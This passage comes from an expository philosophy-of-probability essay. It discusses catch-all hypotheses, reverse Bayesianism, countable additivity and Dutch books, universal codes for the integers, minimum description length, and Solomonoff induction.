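She has also learned that x must be at least 0.18, because one part of the old catch-all gives the evidence a high probability. If she doesn't condition on one of the named theories being true, her posterior for unseen matter now lies between 0.05 and 0.15, a much narrower range than before.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which would happen about once in 3,000 visits even to a careless kitchen. She then thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and would make every test positive. If she gives contamination the same prior as a careless kitchen, it is 3,125 times as probable after the five results.

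The method addresses a difficulty that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. On the usual account, evidence that a person is already certain of cannot raise the probability of a new theory, because she cannot learn it again. Yet physicists regarded Mercury's orbit as support for general relativity, even though astronomers had known about it for decades before Einstein explained it. Wenmackers and Romeijn let the physicist set the new theory's prior as though she had not yet used the evidence, and then use the evidence to update that prior.

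Earman worried that new theories would get ever smaller shares of the prior probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer him by leaving the catch-all's prior unspecified, so that nobody can say it is running out. Sterkenburg and de Heide find it unclear what an unspecified probability means, or whether it limits how much a new theory can take, and give the catch-all a definite prior instead. Wenmackers and Romeijn also accept that people can use their method only to decide what to believe on the supposition that one of the named theories is true.

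### A stream of false theories

If a person's list of hypotheses contains the true one from the start and never changes, and the person updates by Bayes' theorem, their predictions will, with probability 1, converge to the true probabilities as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that this convergence can fail under open-minded Bayesianism, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

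In their main example, a coin is fair and that hypothesis is already on the list. From time to time, somebody looks at the flips so far and makes up a hypothesis that fits them perfectly but predicts the next flip badly. Suppose that the fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of 0.9 and that, after 20 flips, a new hypothesis of this kind is given a prior of 0.001, taken from the catch-all. The observed sequence has a probability of about one in a million if the coin is fair, but 1 under the new hypothesis. The new hypothesis is now more than 1,000 times as probable as the true one, and it dominates the prediction for the next flip.

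Later flips will count against this new theory, but by then someone may have proposed another. If each new theory gets half the probability left in the catch-all, there is always some left for the next. Later theories have smaller priors, but if enough flips pass between one theory and the next, each can fit the past flips enough better than its rivals to make up for this. The person's predictions will therefore be wrong by at least a fixed amount infinitely many times.

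This can only happen if infinitely many false hypotheses are added over time. If their number is finite, the person eventually has a fixed list that includes the truth, and the usual guarantee applies. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists would normally look for new hypotheses only when the existing ones fit badly, but neither they nor Wenmackers and Romeijn give a rule for when to do so.

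Their repair requires a new hypothesis to give the past data the same probability that the person's own successive predictions gave them, so the hypothesis gains no advantage from old evidence. Its posterior when it is introduced then equals its prior, and only its later predictions can raise or lower it. With this change and a limited catch-all, they prove that once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the person's predictions for the next outcome converge on the true probabilities. They leave open whether predictions further ahead also converge.

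With this repair, general relativity would enter the physicist's silent prices at 0.02/0.92, or about 0.02, instead of 0.46, because its success with Mercury would not count. Einstein did not choose a number in his theory to make Mercury's orbit come out right, so ignoring the orbit would throw away the evidence that Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to use. Ignoring the data is sensible when someone has adjusted a hypothesis to fit them.

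Sterkenburg and de Heide also describe a simpler repair, which seems to suit this case better. The person chooses each new theory's posterior directly, but no posterior may exceed a fixed maximum below 1, and their sum must stay within a finite limit. This limit can be larger than 1, so the physicist could give general relativity a posterior of 0.46 and still have plenty left for later theories. The same guarantee holds. Sterkenburg and de Heide regard this version as mainly a technical device, because a limit on the sum of posteriors has no natural interpretation as the probability of a catch-all. Still, it prevents an endless series of false theories from dominating the physicist's predictions without requiring her to ignore the evidence from Mercury.

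### Whether old odds should survive a discovery

In open-minded Bayesianism, discovering a new theory never changes the odds between the old ones. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule of this kind, which they named reverse Bayesianism, for people who discover new actions or consequences. The argument for it is that a person should change only the opinions that a discovery affects. Learning that a third explanation exists does not seem to be a reason to favour one of the first two over the other.

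Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not completely determine the new probabilities. The physicist could give general relativity 0.01 or 0.9 and still satisfy it, as long as the probabilities of the other two stayed in the ratio 2 to 5. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original theory in *Reverse Bayesianism* so that a discovery can also rule out some earlier possibilities.

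Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rational people can break the rule. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late. You become convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

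In another example, you divide the old possibilities more finely without adding a new explanation. You are going to a cinema that will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German. You then realise that the language could be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before.

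A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that these examples contain two steps. You first become aware of the new possibility, with the old odds unchanged, and then you learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second step would be an odd piece of learning, since no new evidence arrives. This is right about the examples, but the two-step description does not seem as artificial to me-->

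## Guessing a number that has no upper limit

Every natural number can be described by starting at 1 and repeatedly adding 1, unlike a theory that has not occurred to anyone. The possible numbers are all known in this sense, although nobody can finish listing them. In 1999 the philosopher Jon Williamson used the example of someone thinking of a natural number. Suppose a friend has chosen the number and will reveal it later. A guesser has to price a ticket for each number, and each ticket pays 1 if the friend chose the number on it.

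For many bets, the guesser doesn't need to list every number. He can price "the number is below 100" by dividing the numbers into two groups, as Ramsey suggested. The difficulty starts when he wants a price for each number.

### A price of 0 for every number

If he has no idea how his friend chose, he may want to give every number the same price. That price would have to be 0, because any positive price exposes him to a sure loss. At 0.001 a ticket, for example, an opponent can sell him tickets on the numbers from 1 to 1,001, for which he pays 1.001 in total and gets back at most 1.

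De Finetti allowed the guesser to price a bet on each number at 0 and a bet on "some number" at 1. These prices satisfy finite additivity, which requires the price of a bet on "one of these numbers" to equal the sum of the separate prices when the list is finite. They violate countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite lists, because an infinite sum of zeros is 0 and the bet on "some number" would also have to cost 0. Kolmogorov adopted an axiom equivalent to countable additivity, and most mathematicians have followed him.

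Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity*, confirms that probability can be spread equally over the natural numbers only without countable additivity. A guesser can then price a bet on "even" at 1/2, a bet on "divisible by 3" at 1/3, and a bet on any single number at 0. The zero prices do not determine the other two. For example, the price of "even" could be anything from 0 to 1 without allowing a Dutch book that uses finitely many bets.

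Prices of zero do allow a Dutch book that uses infinitely many tickets. An opponent takes one ticket on every number, which costs him nothing, and collects 1 when the friend says her number. Only one ticket pays, so the guesser could settle these bets. Williamson argued from books of this kind that coherent prices must be countably additive, which here means that the prices of all the numbers must add up to 1. If they add up to 0.9, for example, the opponent can buy every ticket for 0.9 and collect 1. If they add up to more than 1, finitely many tickets are enough for a Dutch book, as in the example with 1,001 tickets.

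De Finetti objected that countable additivity forces the guesser to favour some numbers over others. If the prices add up to 1, some finite group of numbers has a combined price above 0.99, and the infinitely many others have a combined price of less than 0.01. He thought a formal axiom should be neutral about this. The bias is reasonable in this example because the friend can only think of numbers she can describe in a lifetime, which excludes all but finitely many. But the axiom would impose the same bias on a guesser who did not know this about her.

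### Whether infinitely many bets count

*Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) explains that de Finetti knew about the infinite book and replied that every Dutch book argument assumes that bets acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. This is not strictly true, because people dislike risk, but de Finetti thought it was close enough when the sums are small and there are only a few bets. The arguments for the ordinary laws of probability need at most three bets at once. He thought that extending the assumption to infinitely many bets begged the question, so he counted prices as coherent if no finite set of bets could exploit them. The zero prices pass this test because any finite set of tickets leaves out some number, and the guesser loses nothing if his friend chose that number.

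The philosopher Vann McGee gave another reason to distrust infinite books, which Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, retells. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The number of tosses is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1. McGee then offers an endless series of bets, which begins like this:

| Bet | Loss | Gain |
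|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first toss is heads | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 12 if it is on toss 2 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 32 if it is on toss 3 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 80 if it is on toss 4 |

Every bet has an expected gain of 1, which for the second bet is 12 × 1/4 − 4 × 1/2. Yet anyone who accepts them all is certain to lose 1. If the first tails is on toss 2, for example, they lose 1 on the first bet, win 12 on the second and lose 12 on the third. Since an infinite book can guarantee a loss even when prices are countably additive, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded that being vulnerable to one is not a sign of irrationality.

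Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's stakes grow without limit, which no real bettor could afford. The statistician David Freedman showed that if the running total of an infinite series of bets must stay within a fixed limit, countably additive prices are the only ones that cannot be exploited. The book against the zeros stays within such a limit, because the opponent never wins more than 1.

This answers McGee but is less effective against de Finetti. Lopez-Wild also describes the permitted series as those in which the expected value of the running total approaches the expected value of the whole. By the guesser's own prices, giving away the first *n* tickets has an expected cost of 0 for every *n*, but giving them all away costs 1, so the book against him fails this test. Freedman's limit on the amount of money avoids this problem but does not explain why someone who accepts each bet has to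 accept all of them.

Howson argued from logic instead of money. He held that a person who is certain of some premises should be certain of whatever follows from them. The guesser who sets every price at 0 is certain that the number is not 1, certain that it is not 2, and so on. Together these statements imply that his friend has no number, but he is certain that she has one. Howson proposed the rule that if every statement on an endless list has probability 1, so does the statement that they are all true. This rules out the guesser's prices. The rule is weaker than countable additivity, which Howson left open, and it would allow prices that are all above 0 and add up to 0.9.

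Howson also relied on an example that the mathematician Lester Dubins sent to de Finetti. Suppose the guesser thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that his friend got her number by tossing a coin until it landed tails. Otherwise she chose it in some way for which he prices every number at 0. Whatever number she says had a positive probability if she used the coin and probability 0 if she did not, so by Bayes' theorem he will then be certain that she used the coin. He knows this before she speaks. An opponent can buy a ticket on "she used the coin" from him for 0.5 now and sell it back to him for 1 afterwards.

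De Finetti said that such results are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them", which Howson considered disingenuous. The example is a stronger objection to the zero probabilities than the original Dutch book, because the opponent needs only two trades. De Finetti could still reply that the guesser's present prices for bets that depend on her answer do not commit him to any price after he hears it, but the guesser would then need another way to learn from her answer.

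### Prefix codes and Kraft's inequality

A guesser who decides that his prices should add up to 1 still has to choose them, and coding theory provides many ready-made sets. Suppose the friend has to send her number using only the digits 0 and 1. If she sends several numbers in a row, the guesser must be able to tell where each one ends.

In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a message can be read in only one way. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives an example with the codewords 0 for *a*, 10 for *b* and 11 for *c*. If the codeword for *c* were 01, the message 010 could mean either *ab* or *ca*.

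Short codewords are scarce. If one codeword is 0, every other codeword has to begin with 1. Kraft's inequality makes this exact: if the codewords have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, then

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

The University of Helsinki's *Kraft’s and McMillan’s Inequalities* proves this by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. The digit 0 selects the left half of the current interval, and 1 selects the right half, so the codeword 10 selects the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4. A codeword with l digits selects a stretch of length 2^(−l), and two stretches overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other. In a prefix code, no stretches overlap, so the lengths of the stretches add up to at most 1, even if there are infinitely many.

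The converse also holds. Given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, we can lay out the stretches from left to right, starting with the longest, and read off a codeword for each.

The guesser's prices must satisfy this same limit to avoid a finite Dutch book. If he gives a number with a codeword of l digits the price 2^(−l), no finite set of bets on the numbers can guarantee him a loss. Each price is also the probability that a series of fair coin flips, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0, begins with that number's codeword, so an extra digit halves the price. De Finetti's price of 0 corresponds to an infinitely long codeword. If every number had that price, the friend could never finish sending hers.

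### The Elias gamma code

The information theorist Peter Elias described several codes for the natural numbers. To use the one known as the gamma code, write the number in binary and put zeros in front of it, one fewer than it has digits:

- 1 is 1 in binary, so it needs no zeros and its codeword is 1.
- 5 is 101, so its codeword is 00101, which has 5 digits.
- 100 is 1100100, so its codeword has six zeros and then those seven digits, or 13 in total.

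The recipient counts the zeros before the first 1 to learn how many more digits to read. The guesser's prices are 1/2 for the number 1, 1/32 for 5 and 1/8192 for 100.

To add up all the prices, we can group the numbers by how many binary digits they have. There are 2^(k−1) numbers with k digits, and each has a codeword of length 2k − 1, so their prices add up to 2^(−k). The price of 1 is 1/2, the prices of 2 and 3 add up to 1/4, those of 4 to 7 add up to 1/8, and so on, so the total is exactly 1.

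A one-sentence rule therefore gives the guesser countably additive prices for infinitely many numbers. But he still needs a complete list of alternatives, which the rule provides by specifying a codeword for every natural number and for nothing else. If the friend might be thinking of −3 or a half, the code's designer has left out a possibility.

### When the prices add up to less than 1

Grünwald describes a slightly simpler code. Find the smallest power of two, 2^m, that is at least as large as the number. Send m zeros, then a 1, and then m digits that pick out the number from the list 1, 2, …, 2^m. The codeword for 5 has 7 digits and the one for 100 has 15. This code is wasteful because half of the list (when m is at least 1) consists of numbers that already have shorter codewords. The prices add up to

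1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 3/4.

Grünwald suggests treating a shortfall like this as probability assigned to an imagined outcome that never appears. In data compression, the only harm is that some messages are longer than necessary, but the guesser would have to decide what the missing quarter means for his bets.

If he sells tickets at these prices, an opponent can buy one on every number for 0.75 in total and collect 1. If he instead prices "no number at all" at 0.25, the opponent can make a certain profit with one bet by selling him that ticket. The price is reasonable only if the ticket could pay, for example because his friend might refuse to answer or turn out to have been thinking of pi. The missing quarter would then be like the 0.10 left over for an abandoned match.

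De Finetti's finite version of coherence also allows the guesser to price "the number is above N" at more than 0.25 however large N is. The prices of the individual numbers then add up to 0.75, and the remaining quarter of the probability belongs to no particular number. Howson's rule permits this too, because every number has a positive price. Someone who accepts countable additivity and is sure that there is a number has to raise the prices until they add up to 1, for example by dividing each of them by 0.75.

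A shortfall also leaves other prices undecided. The odd numbers in this code have a combined price of 9/16 and the even ones 3/16, so "odd" can cost anything from 0.56 to 0.81. With the gamma code it must cost exactly 0.75, because the number 1 has half the probability and the rest is split equally between odd and even. The gamma code's prices are coherent, but they needn't match anyone's opinion, and someone with no information about the friend might reasonably refuse to pay 0.75 for "odd".

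### Choosing between codes

Other codes give different prices. Elias's delta code first sends the number of binary digits in gamma code, and then the digits themselves without the initial 1. Jorma Rissanen, a Finnish information theorist, took this idea further. As *Information-Theoretic Preliminaries* explains, he repeated the step as often as possible, so that the code describes the length of the number, then the length of that length, and so on. He also allowed lengths that are not whole numbers, since only the prices matter. In his formula, the length for n is

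log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + log₂ log₂ log₂ n + … + log₂ 2.865,

where the sum includes only the positive terms. The constant 2.865, according to *Integer Distributions*, makes the prices add up to 1. For the number 5, the length is 2.32 + 1.22 + 0.28 + 1.52 = 5.34 digits, which gives a price of about 1/40. These prices are Rissanen's universal prior for the integers.

| Code | Digits for 1 | Digits for 5 | Digits for 100 | Digits for 1,000,000 |
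|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias gamma | 1 | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Elias delta | 1 | 5 | 11 | 28 |
| Rissanen's formula | 1.5 | 5.3 | 12.9 | 29.1 |
| Coin tosses until tails | 1 | 5 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The prices in every row add up to 1, so coherence gives no reason to prefer any of them. The gamma code and Rissanen's formula give nearly the same price for 100, but the formula's price for a million is about a thousand times as high. *Universal Codes for Integers* (Allison, Konagurthu and Schmidt, 2021) compares three more codes, in which the number 16 takes 7, 9 or 11 digits. The price of 16 therefore ranges from 1/128 to 1/2048.

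If the guesser knows how his friend chooses, he can pick the code that gives the shortest messages on average. Grünwald explains that this is the code whose prices equal the true probabilities. If she tosses a coin until it lands tails and chooses the number of tosses, the code in the last row averages 2 digits and the gamma code about 2.3. But his knowledge then determines the code, so the code cannot be the source of his prices.

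*Universal codeword sets and representations of the integers* (Elias, 1975) gives a reason for using the gamma code that does not depend on knowing the probabilities. A universal code, such as the gamma code, has an average length less than some fixed multiple of the best possible average, whatever the probabilities are. Suppose the friend is equally likely to choose any number up to 1,000. The best code averages about 10 digits and the gamma code about 17, but the code based on coin tosses averages 500. The gamma code is never the best choice by much, but it avoids averages this far above the best possible.

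This guarantee requires that more probable messages get shorter codewords. The gamma code meets this condition if small numbers are at least as probable as large ones. If the friend usually picks someone's birth year, the guesser would have to reorder the numbers first, and to do that he needs an opinion about which ones she is likely to pick.

Another possible reason is that a good code should favour small numbers as little as possible. For a finite list, the code that gives every item the same length has the shortest worst case, which is a version of the principle of indifference. No code can give every natural number the same length, so the lengths have to grow. Merhav (2026), in *Statistical Physics of Coding for the Integers*, considers probabilities proportional to 1/n^β, which have a finite sum only if β is greater than 1. The probabilities implied by the gamma code fall roughly like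 1/n², and those implied by Rissanen's code come much closer to the limit of 1/n.

However, no code has prices that fall more slowly than those of every other code. If a set of prices are all positive and add up to 1, and tₙ is the price of "n or more", we can change the price of n to √tₙ − √tₙ₊₁. The new prices also add up to 1, and each is the old price divided by √tₙ + √tₙ₊₁, which approaches 0 as n grows. For numbers of about a million, this makes the gamma code's prices roughly 500 times as high. We can apply the same step to the new prices, and to Rissanen's, so the guesser needs some other reason to stop at a particular code.

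### Minimum description length

Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, wanted to choose between statistical models by counting the digits needed to write down the observed data. In the simplest version of this method, called minimum description length, the total is the length of a description of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when the hypothesis is used to encode them. A complicated hypothesis may fit the data better but takes longer to describe. Rissanen needed a code for the integers because he converted each of a hypothesis's parameters, such as a coin's probability of landing heads, into an integer. He cut the parameter off at some precision and divided it by that precision, so 0.37 becomes 37 at a precision of 0.01.

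Grünwald uses the example of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. If there are exactly 2,000 1s, a code designed for a coin that lands on 1 a fifth of the time takes about 7,219 digits, compared with 10,000 for writing the sequence out. The sender also has to state the number of 1s, and 2,000 takes 21 digits in gamma code. The total is about 7,240, so the biased coin is a much better hypothesis than a fair one. With Rissanen's formula, the number 2,000 takes about 19 digits instead of 21, which doesn't change the conclusion.

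The choice of code matters much more when someone is pricing a ticket on the number 2,000 itself. The code lengths from the two formulas differ by about 2.4 digits, so one price is more than five times the other. With thousands of observations, the data can outweigh an arbitrary choice of code, but the guesser has no data and only one number to guess.

The method does not require any of the models to be true. Grünwald explains that someone can use a code without believing that the data come from the corresponding probability distribution, or even that such a distribution exists. Preferring short descriptions is a strategy for learning from limited data, and it can work well even in a complicated world. Rissanen went further and considered the search for a true distribution a mistake.

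De Finetti also denied that there are true probabilities, but he thought that a person's prices express an opinion they are prepared to act on. Someone who compresses a file with the gamma code isn't offering to pay 0.75 for a ticket on "odd". The guesser can turn code lengths into coherent prices, but he needs a further reason to bet at those prices.

Later versions of the method are less arbitrary. Grünwald describes a refined form that encodes the data using a whole model at once, with a code chosen for its worst-case performance. This works for a finite number of sufficiently regular models. If the list of models is infinite, statisticians again have to add a code that specifies which model they are using, and they face the same choice as the guesser.

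*On Universal Codes for Integers* (2019) suggests numbering hypotheses and giving each a probability set by the length of the codeword for its number. Under the gamma code, the first theory anyone proposes would get 1/2, the next two 1/8 each and the next four 1/32 each. The physicist could then always price a bet on "a theory after the seventh" at 1/8 of the payout. The catch-all would have a definite probability that never reaches zero, but each theory's probability would depend on the order in which people happened to think of them.

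The guesser has to choose his code before his friend answers, because once she has said 871, anyone can design a code that gives 871 a single digit. Even a code chosen in advance can fail to reflect how likely a person is to think of a number. The gamma code gives 1,000,000 and 1,000,003 codewords of the same length, because both numbers have 20 binary digits, although a person is much more likely to think of a million. To reflect that difference, a code would have to allow descriptions such as "ten to the sixth power", as Kolmogorov complexity does by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces the number.

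## Predicting a sequence by program length

Unlike a codeword in the gamma code, a computer program can describe an object by any pattern that a calculation can reproduce. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) used programs to predict sequences of symbols, basing the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the programs that make a computer print it.

Suppose a forecaster has seen the digits 01010101 and has to price a ticket that pays 1 if the next digit is 0. She has no idea where the digits come from. The next digit must be 0 or 1, so coherence requires only that her prices for the two outcomes add up to 1. Laplace's rule gives 0 a probability of (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 1/2, because it counts the four 0s and four 1s and ignores their order. Most people would notice that the digits alternate and expect another 0. Solomonoff's method expresses this expectation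 as a probability.

### Universal machines

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970. His version uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. The machine reads a program of 0s and 1s from one tape and prints digits on another. It cannot erase a digit it has printed, and it may go on printing for ever.

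Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can imitate all the others. A program for a universal machine can begin with a codeword that identifies another machine and continue with a program for that machine. The codeword works like an interpreter, the software that lets a computer run programs written in another language.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a given universal machine. A million alternating binary digits have a low complexity, because a short program can print "01" 500,000 times. Most sequences cannot be output by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n sequences of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs with fewer than n−10 digits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program that short.

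Solomonoff described this measure before Kolmogorov did, as a step towards his theory of prediction. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Rissanen said he had based minimum description length on Solomonoff's work.

### Adding up the programs

Imagine writing a program by flipping a fair coin for each digit. Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence x is the chance that the output of this random program begins with x:

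M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x.

A program's length counts only the digits that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. So no program in the sum is the beginning of another, and by Kraft's inequality the sum is at most 1. The forecaster finds the probability that the next digit is 0 by dividing M(010101010) by M(01010101).

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs whose output begins with 01010101. Suppose a toy machine, machine A, has just two:

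- The alternating program is 8 digits long and prints 01 over and over again.
- The switching program is 12 digits long and prints 01 four times, followed by nothing but 1s.

Their weights are 2^(−8) and 2^(−12), or 16/4096 and 1/4096. The alternating program prints 0 next and the switching program prints 1, so the probability of 0 is 16/17, or about 0.94.

Solomonoff added up the weights of all the programs instead of using only the shortest. If machine A had sixteen different 12-digit programs that printed a 1 next, their combined weight would equal that of the alternating program, and the probability of 0 would be 1/2.

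### The same digits on another machine

On machine B, the alternating program is 13 digits long and the switching program is 9, perhaps because the designer built in an instruction for "four pairs and then 1s". The weights are now 1/8192 and 16/8192, so the probability of 0 is 1/17. The forecaster has seen the same eight digits but would bet heavily on a 1.

The usual defence against this problem is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines, an object's Kolmogorov complexity on one differs from its complexity on the other by at most c digits, where c is a constant that depends on the machines but not on the object. This is because each machine can imitate the other, so adding a codeword of fixed length converts a program for one into a program for the other.

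Machines A and B are consistent with this theorem. If B has a five-digit codeword for imitating A, it can run A's alternating program with 13 digits. If A has a three-digit codeword for imitating B, it can run B's switching program with 12. Changing machines can therefore change the odds by a factor of up to 2^(5+3), or 256. In this example the odds change by that full factor, from 16 to 1 in favour of 0 to 16 to 1 against it. With codewords of 100 digits each, the factor could be as large as 2^200.

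The theorem is more useful for long sequences, because a difference of 100 digits hardly matters if the shortest program has a million. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that this depends on choosing the machines before the sequence. For any two given machines, the complexities per digit converge as we look at longer sequences. If we choose the sequence first, such as 01010101, we can then find two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like. Even in the long run, for any two versions of Solomonoff's prior there are some sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

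*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes the theory to predict only what holds on every universal machine. For example, as a run of 1s grows, the probability that the next digit is 1 approaches 1 on every machine. But the probability that the ninth digit is 0 after 01010101 depends on the machine. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) acknowledge an earlier result that Solomonoff's prior can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any chosen length. A forecaster who accepts only predictions that hold on every machine therefore gets no price for a ticket on the ninth digit.

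### The convergence theorem

If the digits alternate forever, she will eventually expect this even on machine B. The alternating program always contributes 2^(−13) to M(x), so M(x) never falls below 1/8192. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities she gave to the digits that appeared. Each time she gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, this product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 13 times on machine B and at most 8 times on machine A. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a looser limit of about 1.4 times the length of the program, as a special case of a result that also covers random sources.

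Solomonoff published a convergence theorem for random sources in 1978. It assumes that the source is computable, which means that a program can calculate the probability of each digit given the digits before it. Let l be the length of the codeword that the forecaster's universal machine needs to imitate the source. For the digit at position t, let mₜ be her probability that it is 0 and let μₜ be the true probability. Then

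the expected value of (m₁ − μ₁)² + (m₂ − μ₂)² + … is at most (ln 2)/2 × l, or about 0.35 × l.

According to *The New AI*, the expected deviations have a finite sum over all observations. The proof starts from the fact that M(x) is at least 2^(−l) times the true probability of x, as in the example of alternating digits. A standard inequality then turns this bound on the ratio of the two probabilities into a bound on the squared errors.

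If l is 20, the squared errors add up to at most about 7 on average, so the forecaster can expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more on fewer than 700 digits, however long the sequence is. With probability 1, her predictions converge to the true probabilities.

However, the theorem does not determine when the mistakes will occur. On machine B, the limit of 13 mistakes is larger than the number of digits she has seen, so it does not rule out a mistake on the ninth.

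The assumption of a computable source is also hard to justify. Sterkenburg recalls the statistician Mark Schervish remarking that, as far as he knew, nature was not limited to what statisticians can compute. Defenders of Solomonoff can respond without assuming anything about nature, by comparing the forecaster with other forecasters instead of with the source. Suppose her loss on each digit is −log₂ of the probability she gave it, so that a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2. If a rival's method is a program, then on any sequence, computable or not, her total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the length of the codeword for that method.

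### Where the alternatives are

Solomonoff's formula doesn't mention a list of hypotheses, but there is an equivalent formula that does. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved that every version of his prior is also a weighted average,

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

where ν₁, ν₂ and so on are hypotheses about the source and w₁, w₂ and so on are their prior weights. They also proved the converse, that every weighted average of this kind is a version of Solomonoff's prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, defines the prior by giving hypothesis number i a weight of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number i.

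The list contains every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. Each machine's rules are a finite text, so the machines can all be numbered, which gives a complete list of these hypotheses. The designer of the universal machine supplies the list and its weights by choosing which codewords make it imitate which machines. The forecaster can use the definition even if they can name only a few of the hypotheses.

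Solomonoff's prior would have helped the physicist who had not thought of general relativity in 1914. If a program can calculate the theory's predictions, the theory was already on the list with a positive weight. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* says that this approach has the advantage of avoiding the problem of old evidence. She would need a catch-all only for theories whose predictions no program can approximate in this way. But to benefit from general relativity's place on the list, she would have to run its program along with infinitely many others, which nobody can do.

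Dessalles is therefore right that the observer needs no list of alternatives, at least to state the prior. But the prior still depends on a list that someone fixed before the first digit appeared, and its weights determine whether 0 gets a probability of 16/17 or 1/17.

Sterkenburg points out that the convergence theorem needs only a positive weight for every hypothesis, not a preference for short programs, and that any set of weights favours short descriptions in some code. Sterkenburg (2016) had argued earlier, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, that the supposed preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a program can calculate the source.

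Someone also has to turn the observations into 0s and 1s. The two digits are fixed in advance, but this doesn't require a complete list of possible observations. A person drawing marbles could number the colours in order of appearance and write each number in gamma code. Red, blue, red, red and green would be 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3, or 101011011, and any new colour would have a codeword. As before, the answer may depend on which colours the person counts as the same.

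### Programs that print nothing more

Suppose machine A also has a 10-digit program that prints 01010101 and then runs for ever without printing anything else. The program's weight is 4/4096, so M(01010101) rises from 17/4096 to 21/4096. The probability that the next digit is 0 is now 16/21, and the probability that it is 1 is 1/21. The remaining 4/21 is the probability that no further digit is printed.

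A forecaster who is certain that there will be a ninth digit can divide both prices by their total, 17/21, as with a code whose prices add up to less than 1. This brings the price of 0 back to 16/17. Some writers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence, or even the universe, will end. Sterkenburg replies that if such an ending can be observed, it should have its own code in the digits.

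The silent program also shows why nobody can compute the prior. To leave the program out of the calculation for the ninth digit, the forecaster would have to know that it will never print one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish, and the same is true of whether it will ever print another digit. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable for a similar reason, since a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the object.

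She can approximate M(x) by running all the programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when it has printed x. The estimate never falls and approaches the true value, but she cannot tell how close it is. Her price for the next digit, however, can rise or fall. Suppose she scales her prices to add up to 1. If the switching program prints its ninth digit after a second and the alternating program takes a week, her price for 0 will be 0 for a week and then jump to 16/17. If the silent program prints a 1 a year later, the price will drop to 16/21.

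A better design could not avoid this difficulty. Sterkenburg shows that no computable method converges on every computable sequence, adapting an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable forecasting method, we can build a sequence one digit at a time by calculating the method's probabilities for the next digit and choosing a digit to which it gives 1/2 or less. For example, if the method gives 0 a probability of 16/17, the next digit is 1. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2. Solomonoff's prior converges on all computable sequences only because it is not computable.

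Sterkenburg also asks why a forecaster willing to accept an incomputable method should prefer Solomonoff's. The forecaster could instead average over all computable probability distributions. Like Solomonoff's method, that average is incomputable and converges for every computable source, but it has no missing probability.

### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine, but its defenders reply that if the source is computable, the predictions of forecasters with different machines will converge with probability 1. The prior is also incomputable, but defenders reply that people can use computable approximations, for example by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps.

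Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these answers conflict. If two forecasters use the exact priors of machines A and B, their disagreement will fade, but they cannot calculate their predictions. They can calculate predictions from computable approximations, but these do not always converge, so the forecasters may go on disagreeing forever, even about a computable source.

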